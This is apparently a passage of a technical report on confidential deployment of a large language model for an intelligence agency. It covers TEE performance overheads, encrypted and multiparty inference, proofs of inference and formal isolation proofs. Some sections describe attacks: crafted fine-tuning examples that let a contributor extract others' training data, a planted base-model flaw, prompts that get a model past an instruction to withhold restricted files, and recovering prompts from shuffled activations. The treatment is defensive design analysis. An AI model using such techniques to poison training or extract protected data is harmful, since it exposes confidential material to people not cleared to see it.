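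Someone who contributes documents can do something similar. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 50 crafted examples to about 5,000 honest ones. The share of other people's training questions that they could extract almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% on one model and from 1.90% to 5.85% on another. The best filter they tried for finding the crafted examples scored 0.378 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed examples and false alarms.

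An intelligence archive is exposed to this because it contains intercepted messages, foreign reports and other text that outsiders wrote. The agency can limit how much of the training set comes from any one source and have people review material from the least trusted sources. The source records from the first step of the procedure would also let it retrain without a source that later proved hostile.

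### Proving what the model was trained on

The agency may later need to show which documents went into an adapter, or that the provider didn't cut the training short. Because the whole job runs in a TEE, the training program can sign a record of its inputs, settings and finished adapter, and anyone who trusts the attestation can trust that record.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check training that runs on ordinary GPUs outside a TEE. It divides the job into a grid of blocks, each covering, for example, four layers of the model and eight training steps. The provider saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks blocks at random. A CPU-based TEE recomputes each chosen block from its saved inputs and compares the results with the saved outputs,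 allowing for small rounding differences. Each block's inputs are another block's outputs, so the checks form a chain back to the published hash of the base model and the customer's own hashes of the data.

If the provider tampers with k blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of them all, the chance of detection is about

1 − (1 − π)^k

Jin and colleagues calculated the chances for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,048 samples:

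| What the provider did | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the training samples | 20%, chosen at random | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the training samples | 10%, all where data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Altered 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

AFTUNE is therefore good at catching a provider that cuts corners, but much weaker against a single careful change unless the customer checks every block. With LoRA, it increased training time by 16% for the Llama model and 13% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Checking one block of the Llama model took 34 seconds. The saved values for the 2,048 samples took up 115 gigabytes. At that rate, 100,000 samples would need about 5.6 terabytes, and a model of the agency's size would need more.

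The design can't replace the agency's TEE, because the provider sees all the training data. It could still serve as a second check inside the protected system. If someone forged the main server's attestation and altered the adapter, recomputing some blocks on a separate server might reveal the change, though the documents would already have leaked. The agency would have to encrypt the saved values, since they include activations that could reveal the text.

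AFTUNE also accepts honest training on bad inputs. Jin and colleagues argue that a provider can't tamper with the base model to target a particular customer, because the provider publishes the model's hash before the two sign a contract. But the flaw that Zhang and colleagues planted works against anyone who later fine-tunes the model, so publishing the hash early doesn't protect against it.

### Analysts with different access rights

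Suppose all 500 analysts may read the agency's general reports, 150 of them may also read programme A's files, and 50 of those 150 may also read programme B's. A single adapter trained on all three sets of documents could reveal programme B's files to anyone who asked the right question. Instructing the model not to reveal them would be a poor safeguard, because the model would still contain the material and an analyst might find a prompt that gets around the instruction.

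The agency should instead train three adapters: one on the general reports, one on those plus programme A, and one on all three collections. The inference program chooses the adapter based on the analyst's login, and neither the analyst nor the model can change that choice. All three adapters share one copy of the 400-gigabyte base model and add at most about 5 gigabytes.

Extraction then matters much less, because analysts can extract only text that they already have permission to read. The agency could reasonably train these adapters without differential privacy to preserve accuracy, if it handles the adapter files at the same classification as the documents. It would need differential privacy, or a different set of documents, to give an adapter to people without access to the originals. The general reports go into all three adapters, so the adapters' ε values would add up for those reports.

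This arrangement works for a few large groups but becomes unwieldy with many small ones. Five programmes with independent access lists could require 32 adapters, including one for analysts with only general access. Training one adapter per programme and adding them together for each analyst would take less compute, but the combined adapters might give worse answers, and the agency would have to test them.

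It is better not to train on the most restricted files. The service can instead search the files that the analyst is allowed to read and put the relevant passages in the prompt. If the agency withdraws a document, it can delete the document from the search index the same day, whereas removing it from an adapter requires retraining the adapter.

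## Measuring what the protection costs in speed

Confidential mode slows an AI server, and how much depends mostly on the software. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3% for inference with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with standard software. Training on eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Other measurements are less favourable, especially for training adapters.

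### How to run a fair comparison

A fair test changes only the protection. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on one Intel server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks, model files and GPUs. One run used an ordinary virtual machine, and the other used a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode. The difference in speed is the combined effect of protecting the CPU and the GPUs. It excludes the slowdown from using a virtual machine at all, which Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, put at about 2 to 5% on Intel processors.

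Speed comparisons can be misleading when the protected and unprotected tests use different set-ups. Dong and Wang (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 25.67 tokens per second under TDX and only 10.25 without it. They ran the TDX test in a virtual machine and the other in a software container, which probably explains the difference, since encrypting memory can't make a processor 2.5 times faster.

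The tester should also restart the machine before each run, because earlier jobs can leave a confidential GPU in a bad state. For this reason, one of Asad and Grunseid's first tests showed a 16% loss when the true figure was 2%. Confidential mode restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers because they could leak secrets, and the usual timing function can return a negative number. Asad and Grunseid used total running time or a separate GPU clock instead.

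Single runs are too noisy to measure a loss of a few percent. At one setting, two pairs of runs showed losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. Asad and Grunseid then ran that setting five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, and got median losses of 3.6% and 2.8%.

### The cost of sending commands

The CPU controls the GPU by sending it commands, each of which starts one small calculation. On a B200, sending a command took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. Encryption used only 0.5% of the CPU's time during this work, so most of the extra time comes from the protected route each command has to take.

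The delay adds up because generating one token can take nearly 200 commands. Asad and Grunseid tested a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on vLLM, a popular inference program. They ran the test with eight requests running at once, so each step added one token to each answer.

| | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1,772 | 1,179 |
| Time per step | 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms | 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms |

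The extra 2.28 milliseconds match about 185 commands at just over 12 microseconds each. Time per step rises by half, so throughput falls by a third. When the server handles more requests at once, each step takes longer but the extra time stays the same, so it becomes a smaller share of the step. Asad and Grunseid expect the throughput loss to fall towards 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service.

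Grouping the commands removes most of the slowdown. The CUDA graphs feature records a sequence of commands once, and the CPU can then replay it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tried this with a small program that imitates a 36-layer language model and sends 181 commands per step.

| How the CPU sends the commands | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
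| As one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

vLLM already used graphs in the Qwen test, but it splits them at every attention layer, which is why it still sent about 185 commands.

The 12-microsecond figure is a minimum. The first row of the table implies about 20 microseconds of extra time per command. Asad and Grunseid measured a total of about 31 microseconds per command when all eight GPUs belonged to one virtual machine.

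### Waiting for each token to come back

Inference programs normally prepare the next step while the latest tokens are still being copied from the GPU to the CPU. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for that copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. On SGLang, another inference program, this reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's throughput by 34 to 39%.

The remedy is to move the wait to a separate thread. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in ordinary mode. With this and other patches from NVIDIA, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost less than 1% of its speed with up to 32 requests at once, although it lost 6.5% on one workload with long prompts and answers. The larger model would probably have lost less than the 8-billion-parameter model even without the patches, because its steps take longer.

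Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, doubt that the number of commands explains vLLM's losses. They work for Phala, another confidential computing company, and tested a B300. Almost all the lost time appeared in 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU, which took an average of 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. But changing how vLLM made those copies barely helped. Changing one setting so that vLLM stopped overlapping steps raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in ordinary mode. Something other than the copies may therefore have caused the program to wait during them.

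Yin and Wang also tried a separate thread, which by their figures closed only about half the gap. They write that it closed up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the share of ordinary throughput it reached. The agency doesn't need to determine the cause, since both accounts support using a patched program or turning off the overlap.

### Traffic between GPUs

When a model is split across Blackwell GPUs, they encrypt the partial results they exchange at every layer. On four B200s, the operation that adds up results from all the GPUs ran at 156 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 185 in ordinary mode, so each large exchange took about 19% longer. If the GPUs spent a fifth of each step waiting for these exchanges, the step would take about 4% longer.

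Asad and Grunseid's table lists a 10% loss of speed for this operation, but a drop from 185 to 156 is 16%. They also give 10% for another kind of exchange, where the drop from 149 to 130 is 13%. Their rate for copying data from the CPU to the GPU is about 10 gigabytes per second in one section and 3.5 in another. Yin and Wang measured 11 on a B300, so 10 is the better guide for large copies. These mistakes don't change the measured inference losses, but anyone who used the 10% figure to predict the slowdown of another workload would underestimate it.

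Encryption may not be the main reason for the delay. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, compared B300s with H200s, which are Hopper GPUs and so don't encrypt these links. Confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on the B300s and 9 to 13 on the H200s. Verma and Drean suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware is responsible. On Blackwell, confidential mode also makes the GPUs add up results themselves instead of leaving it to the switch between them, because the switch is outside the protected area.

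Splitting a model across no more GPUs than necessary helps limit the slowdown. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3% of its speed to the protection on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight.

### When inference loses more than 3%

The 3% result is for prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 32 requests at once. Asad and Grunseid also tried other workloads on the same eight GPUs, mostly with one run in each mode.

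| Prompt length | Answer length | Requests at once | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 128 | 5.4% |
| 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens | 32 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens | 32 | 14.4% |
| 32,768 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 16 | None measurable |

Short answers lose the most speed because processing the prompt causes a burst of traffic between the GPUs, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. Analysts who mostly want brief replies would therefore see a larger slowdown than the headline figure.

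NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance. In its own tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300s with patched SGLang, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%. These results broadly agree with Asad and Grunseid's, though NVIDIA has an even more obvious interest in the outcome.

Verma and Drean, who work for Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential inference, report much larger losses with unpatched vLLM. On eight B300s, the time between tokens more than doubled for a single short request and rose by 49% with 32 long requests. With software adapted to confidential mode, they saw increases as low as 1%. They also warn against speculative decoding, in which the program predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together. This requires extra communication between the CPU and GPU, and it raised the overhead on one GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

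### Fine-tuning

Training results vary more than the headline range of 10 to 13%, which excludes Asad and Grunseid's run with 8-bit numbers. That run took 24% longer. The table converts every result to lost throughput, which is slightly smaller than the increase in time.

| Source | Training job on eight GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit, B200 | 12% |
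| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, 8-bit, B200 | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, B200 | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | All weights of Llama 3.3 70B, B300 | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B, B300 | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | All weights of Gemma 4 31B, H200 | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | LoRA adapter for Gemma 4 31B, H200 | 32% |

Training adapters loses more speed than full training because each step needs less computation but almost as many commands and exchanges. The agency plans to train adapters, so it should expect to lose about 30% of its speed until it has tested its own job. Verma and Drean ran each job only once per mode, but adapters lost more than full training with both models.

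*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger slowdown. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long with the largest GPT-2 model. But Lee and colleagues couldn't get NVIDIA's drivers for protected multi-GPU training, so they imitated the encryption with their own code running on the GPUs. The tests on real hardware supersede their totals. Their remedy of sending gradients in fewer, larger batches is still useful, and it cut the GPT-2 slowdown to about 3 times.

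### Older GPUs and ordinary processors

Results for the H100 also differ. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, measured losses of 4 to 8% with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They rented two different types of machine from Microsoft's Azure cloud, one confidential and one not, so their comparison was less strict than Asad and Grunseid's.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report throughput gaps of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model. They divided the difference in throughput by the lower figure, measured in confidential mode. Dividing by the throughput without confidential mode, as the other studies do, gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. They didn't trace the cause of the slowdown, but the Blackwell results suggest that the inference software could account for much of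 the difference between their figures and ETH Zurich's.

Wang and colleagues also found that the larger model reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode. A server that seems only slightly slower in a test with few requests can therefore become unusable when many arrive at once. The researchers recommend 15 to 25% spare capacity for similar single-GPU services.

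Small models can run without a GPU. On one Intel processor, Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7% compared with running directly on the machine. With two processors the loss was 12 to 24%, partly because the link between them is also encrypted and partly because TDX did not apply settings for where to place the model in memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model handling few requests at once, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests.

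The agency's main model is far too large to run on CPUs, but its document search could. Chrapek and colleagues ran a complete search system inside TDX, and it lost only 6 to 7% of its speed.

### Why swapping models is much slower

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an H100 that kept switching between three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher in ordinary mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31 to 41%. With a 40-second deadline, the server finished about 50% of requests on time in confidential mode and 70% in ordinary mode.

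A model that stays on the GPU exchanges only a few kilobytes with the CPU for each token, but swapping in a model sends all of it through the encrypted connection. At 10 gigabytes per second, a 16-gigabyte model takes at least 1.6 seconds to copy, compared with about 0.3 seconds at the ordinary speed of 55 gigabytes per second. The GPU can't process requests during the copy.

Moving the KV cache out of GPU memory and back causes the same problem on a smaller scale. In Yin and Wang's test, restoring about a gigabyte of cache increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off vLLM's overlap reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds.

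The agency can avoid most of this. Its three adapters are small enough to stay on the GPUs alongside the base model, so the server can switch between them without copying anything.

### How many servers the agency needs

Suppose each of the 500 analysts asks for 50 answers of 500 tokens in an eight-hour day. That is 12.5 million tokens, or an average of 434 per second. If demand peaks at five times the average, the service must produce about 2,200 tokens per second.

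The number of servers depends on the model's design. MiniMax-M2.7 uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters for each token, and Asad and Grunseid stored the parameters at about four bits each. On eight B200s in confidential mode, the model produced 2,068 tokens per second with 512-token answers and 32 requests at once. With longer answers and 128 requests at once, it produced 5,717 tokens per second. If the supplier's model is similar, one server should be enough, with a second as a spare.

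A model that uses all 200 billion parameters for every token would be much slower. Yin and Wang's confidential B300 produced 2,022 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model of this kind. Scaling that up to eight GPUs and 200 billion parameters gives

2,022 × 8 × 31 ÷ 200 ≈ 2,500 tokens per second

This estimate is optimistic because it ignores traffic between GPUs. The agency should plan for two servers and a spare. The same calculation for ordinary mode gives about 2,900, so the protection alone doesn't require an extra server. Badly configured software might require one, since a 35% loss would reduce 2,900 to about 1,900.

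An adapter that takes 10 hours to train in ordinary mode would take about 14 at a 30% loss of speed. The agency could train it overnight on the spare server.

Restarts also need planning. In confidential mode, vLLM's standard loader took 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model, while Yin and Wang's improved loader took 8.4 seconds with its connections to the GPU already prepared. At the same rates, the agency's 400 gigabytes would take about half an hour with the standard loader or about a minute with the improved one.

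### What remains unmeasured

The agency should test the following on its own hardware before it settles the size of its order, because these studies leave them open:

- **Traffic between machines.** Confidential mode blocks the direct route from a GPU to the network card. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 in ordinary mode, but none of the Blackwell studies measured it. It matters if the agency trains all the model's weights across several servers, or uses separate servers to read prompts and write answers.
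- **AMD processors with Blackwell GPUs.** All four sets of Blackwell results come from Intel TDX machines, whereas the release policy described earlier assumes AMD servers.
- **Attestation and key release.** These happen mainly at start-up, but they could delay recovery after a failure.
- **The slowest answers.** Most of the published figures are averages or medians, which can hide long waits for a few analysts.
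- **The service's other safeguards.** Nobody has measured the combined cost of the safer tokenizer, separate caches, padding and misuse filter on a busy confidential server.

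## Computing on encrypted data without trusted hardware

With a TEE, the agency loses only some speed, but it has to trust the chip makers and guard the servers. Cryptographic methods can hide a prompt even from a machine that an attacker fully controls, but their overhead is much higher. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 such systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and estimate that running a 70-billion-parameter model this way would cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as running it unprotected.

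### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, a server computes on ciphertexts that it can't decrypt. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) gives the defining property for multiplication as

Dec(Enc(x) ⊙ Enc(y)) = x · y

where ⊙ is an operation on the ciphertexts. A similar rule holds for addition.

A toy scheme shows how this can work. Suppose the agency's secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a digit, the agency adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,009:

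3 + 20 + 57 × 1,009 = 57,536

2 + 10 + 84 × 1,009 = 84,768

To decrypt a ciphertext, the key holder divides it by 1,009 and keeps the last digit of the remainder. If the server adds the two ciphertexts, it gets 142,304, which leaves a remainder of 35 and decrypts to 5. If it multiplies them, it gets 4,877,211,648, which leaves 276 and decrypts to 6. The server has computed 3 + 2 and 3 × 2 without learning the inputs or the results.

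The multiples of 10 are noise, which makes the key harder to find, but multiplication makes the noise grow. If the server multiplies the result by an encryption of 1 with noise of 20, the hidden value becomes 276 × 21 = 5,796. This is larger than the key, so the remainder after dividing by the key is 751, and the answer decrypts to 1 instead of 6. Real schemes use far larger numbers, but they also allow only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh the ciphertext in a slow step called bootstrapping.

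#### The trouble with softmax

Most of the recent systems use CKKS, an encryption scheme that packs thousands of approximate numbers into each ciphertext. It can add and multiply, which is enough to apply a model's weights. But a transformer also uses softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, and normalisation, which keeps values at a similar scale. These need exponentials, division and square roots, which CKKS cannot compute directly.

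Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, replace these functions with polynomials. A polynomial is accurate enough if its degree d satisfies

d ≥ h(C/τ)^(1/s)

where h is half the width of the input range, τ is the permitted error, and C and s depend on how smooth the function is. By this bound, doubling the range doubles the degree, and higher degrees mean more multiplications and more bootstrapping.

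Language models occasionally produce very large values, which widen the range. Fan and colleagues reduce these values by adding a fixed public opening to each prompt and by rotating the weights to spread large values over many positions. They choose the ranges from sample text and add a margin, but an unusual prompt could still produce values outside them and get a wrong answer.

Das and colleagues say that the non-linear steps account for most of the computation, which reverses the usual pattern. This may not hold for larger models. In *MOAI* (2026), Llama-3-8B took about 24 seconds per layer on a one-token input, and at least three quarters of that time was spent multiplying by the weights. Improving softmax alone wouldn't make a model of the agency's size fast.

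#### Current speeds

The fastest results are for reading a prompt. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed 128 private tokens with Llama-3-8B in 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. Fan and colleagues' open-source system took 366.4 seconds on one H100. These times exclude writing an answer, which needs another pass through the model for every token. *Cachemir* (2026) adapts the KV cache to encrypted text generation.

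*OpenPcc* gives a speed of about 0.2 generated tokens per second for THOR, a 2025 encrypted inference system. That figure is probably the speed at which THOR processes input, because THOR ran BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model that analyses text but doesn't generate any. You et al. give THOR's reported time as 602 seconds on one A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. For a 128-token input, a common length in these tests, that is 0.21 tokens per second. The software from You et al. runs the same kind of computation on one A100 in 24.6 seconds.

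Bel-0, a research preview from the company Belfort, runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts. Belfort's *Current limitations* says that it serves one user at a time and limits the prompt to 128 tokens and the prompt and answer together to 513. A page of a report wouldn't fit in the prompt. The encrypted KV cache has to stay in GPU memory, so longer texts need more memory as well as more time.

The eight-GPU system from You and colleagues would take about nine minutes to process a 128-token prompt with the agency's model. This assumes that the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters and that the model's data can reach the GPUs quickly enough.

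These systems also leave the weights unencrypted on the server, so the supplier would have to run the server itself to protect its model. The agency's prompts would stay secret, but its secret adapter would be unencrypted on the supplier's machine. Encrypting the adapter would mean multiplying ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which is slower than multiplying them by unencrypted weights.

### Secure multiparty computation

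In secure multiparty computation, several parties each hold a random-looking share of the data. Suppose an agency wants to hide the number 42. It picks one share, 87, at random and calculates the other, 55, so that the two add up to 142, which becomes 42 when everyone keeps only the last two digits. It splits a second number, 15, into 30 and 85 in the same way.

Working modulo 100, one party adds its shares, 87 and 30, to get 17, and the other adds 55 and 85 to get 40. The two results add up to 57, the sum of the inputs 42 and 15. Each share alone could belong to any number from 0 to 99. The parties must never combine their shares of an input, because anyone with both shares can recover it.

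Multiplying two hidden numbers, x and y, takes some preparation. The parties first obtain shares of random numbers a and b and of their product, c = ab. They reveal only the differences d = x − a and e = y − b, and then use their shares to compute

xy = c + db + ea + de

The differences look random as long as the parties never reuse a and b. The parties exchange messages for each multiplication, and functions such as softmax need many exchanges.

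If the agency and supplier are the two parties, collusion isn't a concern, since each would only be giving away its own secret. If the agency instead hires two cloud companies, it has to trust them not to pool their shares, which a government with power over both could force them to do. Some systems also use a dealer to supply the random numbers, and the dealer mustn't collude with either party.

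Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems they reviewed assume that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees. Only four defend against a party that cheats.

#### Time and data per token

The table combines results from Das et al., You et al. and Fan et al. SIGMA (2024) and PUMA (2023) are still useful benchmarks because no fully encrypted system in the review has run a dense model larger than the 13-billion-parameter one SIGMA ran.

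| System and method | Model size | Hardware | Tokens per second | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE, homomorphic | 8 billion | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 5.9, reading only | Encrypted prompt and result |
| Fan and colleagues' system, homomorphic | 8 billion | One H100 | 0.35, reading only | Encrypted prompt and result |
| NEXUS, homomorphic | 7–13 billion range | Four A100s | 0.019 with 32 prompts at once | Encrypted prompt and result |
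| SIGMA, two parties and a dealer | 7–13 billion | GPUs | 0.026–0.043 | 12–19 GB per token, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| PUMA, three parties | 7 billion | Servers on a 20-gigabit network | 0.006 | 2.1 GB per token |
| BumbleBee, two-party hybrid | 7–13 billion range | CPUs | 0.001 | 5.6 GB per token |

The rows aren't a ranking, because Das and colleagues found only one pair of systems, out of 1,891 possible pairs, that they could compare directly. SIGMA's speed, for instance, doesn't include the time needed to deliver its keys. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they expect those keys to total 1.4 terabytes and take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network, compared with 115 seconds for the computation itself.

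Their projections for models with 70 and 405 billion parameters imply that SIGMA would need about four minutes and 117 gigabytes of traffic per token to run the agency's model. A 500-token answer would take 33 hours.

### Combining methods, and leaving parts unencrypted

Hybrids such as BumbleBee keep data protected throughout by using homomorphic encryption for the weight multiplications and multiparty computation for the non-linear steps. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the two methods fit together better. They report cutting delay by a factor of 1.3 to 9.8 compared with earlier hybrids on GPT- and BERT-style models, and traffic during the multiparty steps by a factor of 1.4 to 30.4.

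A model's design can also leak information. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many parts, called experts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecMoE* that a server can learn something about a token by seeing which experts it activates. Their system hides this choice, and with it a model 63 times larger took 15.2 times as long to run.

Other designs save time by encrypting less. They may run some layers on the user's computer and send the intermediate values to the server, or protect those values by shuffling them or adding noise. *Hidden No More* describes an attack that recovers prompts almost perfectly from such intermediate values when the model's weights are public. The attack still works against several shuffling and noise defences.

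Shuffling is weak because it changes the order of the numbers but not their values. An attacker with the weights, such as someone at the supplier, can guess tokens as in the KV cache attack described earlier, then sort both the values computed from each guess and the shuffled values before comparing them. The agency should therefore treat unencrypted intermediate values as readable text. Shuffling doesn't reliably protect the supplier either, since Das and colleagues cite an attack that recovers weights hidden this way. They also leave FLUTE, a partly encrypted 70-billion-parameter system, out of their record of the largest protected models because its protection is weaker.

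### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights to the verifier. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the provider commits to a model, which works like publishing a fingerprint of its weights, and then proves that each response came from that model.

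The proof doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, whose machine needs the unencrypted prompt and weights to compute the answer and build the proof.

Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Suppose a provider says that the product of two large matrices, A and B, is C. The checker picks a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

A verifier can check a claimed matrix product AB = C by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications instead of a full matrix multiplication, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. Proof systems extend such random checks to the whole model and use cryptography to keep the weights hidden.

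Processing time per token has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Anthropic's new system, FlashProve, handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

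This is feasible for the agency. If the supplier's model were similar to Maverick, one H100 would need about 32 hours to prove a day's 12.5 million answer tokens, so two could keep up with the answers, but the prompts would require more. A model that uses all 200 billion parameters for every token would need roughly 12 times as many GPUs. The GPUs would have to be inside the TEE because they have access to the prompts. The proofs would expose a provider that forged an attestation report and swapped the model, but not one that only copied the documents.

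#### What the proof leaves out

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that FlashProve and similar systems prove the computations of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while the provider serves a floating-point version. Small rounding differences can make the two versions give different answers, and then an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave. The agency could avoid this by serving the whole-number version, if it is accurate and fast enough.

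Song's alternative checks random samples of the computation that the provider ran. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model. They don't suit the agency, which also has to worry about someone changing one important word. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples needed from 315 to 2,073.

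Proofs can cover adapter training too. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per training step for a rank-8 adapter with 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours. As with inference, the machine that builds the proof can read the documents.

### Different things to trust

| Method | Who can see the prompt, besides the analyst | What has to hold |
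|---|---|---|
| TEE | Nobody, if the hardware works | The makers' chips, firmware and keys are sound, and nobody tampers with the machine |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody | The underlying mathematical problem is hard, and the analyst's computer keeps the key safe |
| Multiparty computation | Nobody, unless the parties pool their shares | The parties don't collude, and in most systems they also follow the protocol |
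| Zero-knowledge proof | Whoever runs the model | The proof system and the checking software are sound |

Under homomorphic encryption, an interposer on the server's memory would capture only ciphertext, so DDRop and TEE.fail wouldn't expose the prompt. But Fan and colleagues assume that the server performs the requested calculation. A dishonest server could run a different model, and the agency would decrypt a wrong answer without warning. Attestation addresses this in a TEE, but a cryptographic system would also need a proof that the server did the right calculation. None of the methods automatically hides the length of a prompt or the time it was sent.

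### Tasks that suit encryption now

Encrypted computation is practical for short texts and small models when a delay of several seconds is acceptable. You et al. ran BERT-Base on encrypted data in 4.94 seconds on eight H100s. At that speed, the agency could have an outside company's model sort about 17,000 short messages a day by subject without the company seeing them. The encrypted version uses approximations, so the agency would have to test its accuracy.

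Running an 8-billion-parameter model on encrypted data is feasible for an occasional question that is too sensitive for any TEE and short enough to fit. For the analysts' daily work with a 200-billion-parameter model, a TEE in a guarded room is still the only realistic option of these. Of the cryptographic methods, the agency could add proofs of inference first, beginning with a random sample of answers.

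## Proving the isolation software correct

The agency's TEE is partly software. Intel's TDX module and the program on AMD's security processor both help control who can access which memory. The makers test this software, but tests cover only the cases someone thought to try. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. It can rule out whole classes of bugs, but it can't protect against anything the model leaves out.

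### What a proof of isolation establishes

The main property to prove is noninterference. Suppose a hostile virtual machine is observing a server. Write s ≈ t if the observer can't tell state s of the server from state t, and let run(s, α) be the state the server reaches from s after a sequence of steps α. The server has noninterference if, for all states s and t and every allowed sequence α,

s ≈ t ⇒ run(s, α) ≈ run(t, α)

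If two states differ only in a secret, the observer therefore can't discover the difference by waiting or by making requests.

Real systems have to disclose some things. A virtual machine that sends a network packet, for example, has to hand it to the host. If D(s, α) lists everything the rules allow the server to disclose during the run, the property becomes

s ≈ t and D(s, α) = D(t, α) ⇒ run(s, α) ≈ run(t, α)

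The observer can now learn from the permitted disclosures, but from nothing else. A list that is too generous makes the theorem almost worthless.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains the idea with two toy machines, A and B. Each has a public register, which the observer can see, and a private one. Suppose both run a buggy program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1.

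| | Public register before | Private register | Public register after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The machines looked identical before the program ran but different afterwards, so the observer can work out the private values. The program never copies the private register, so a reviewer looking for copied secrets might miss the bug. If the program set the public register to 1 in every case, it would leak nothing.

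A similar error can occur when a hypervisor reuses memory. If it reassigns a page from the agency's virtual machine to the observer's without clearing it first, what the observer reads depends on which document the page held.

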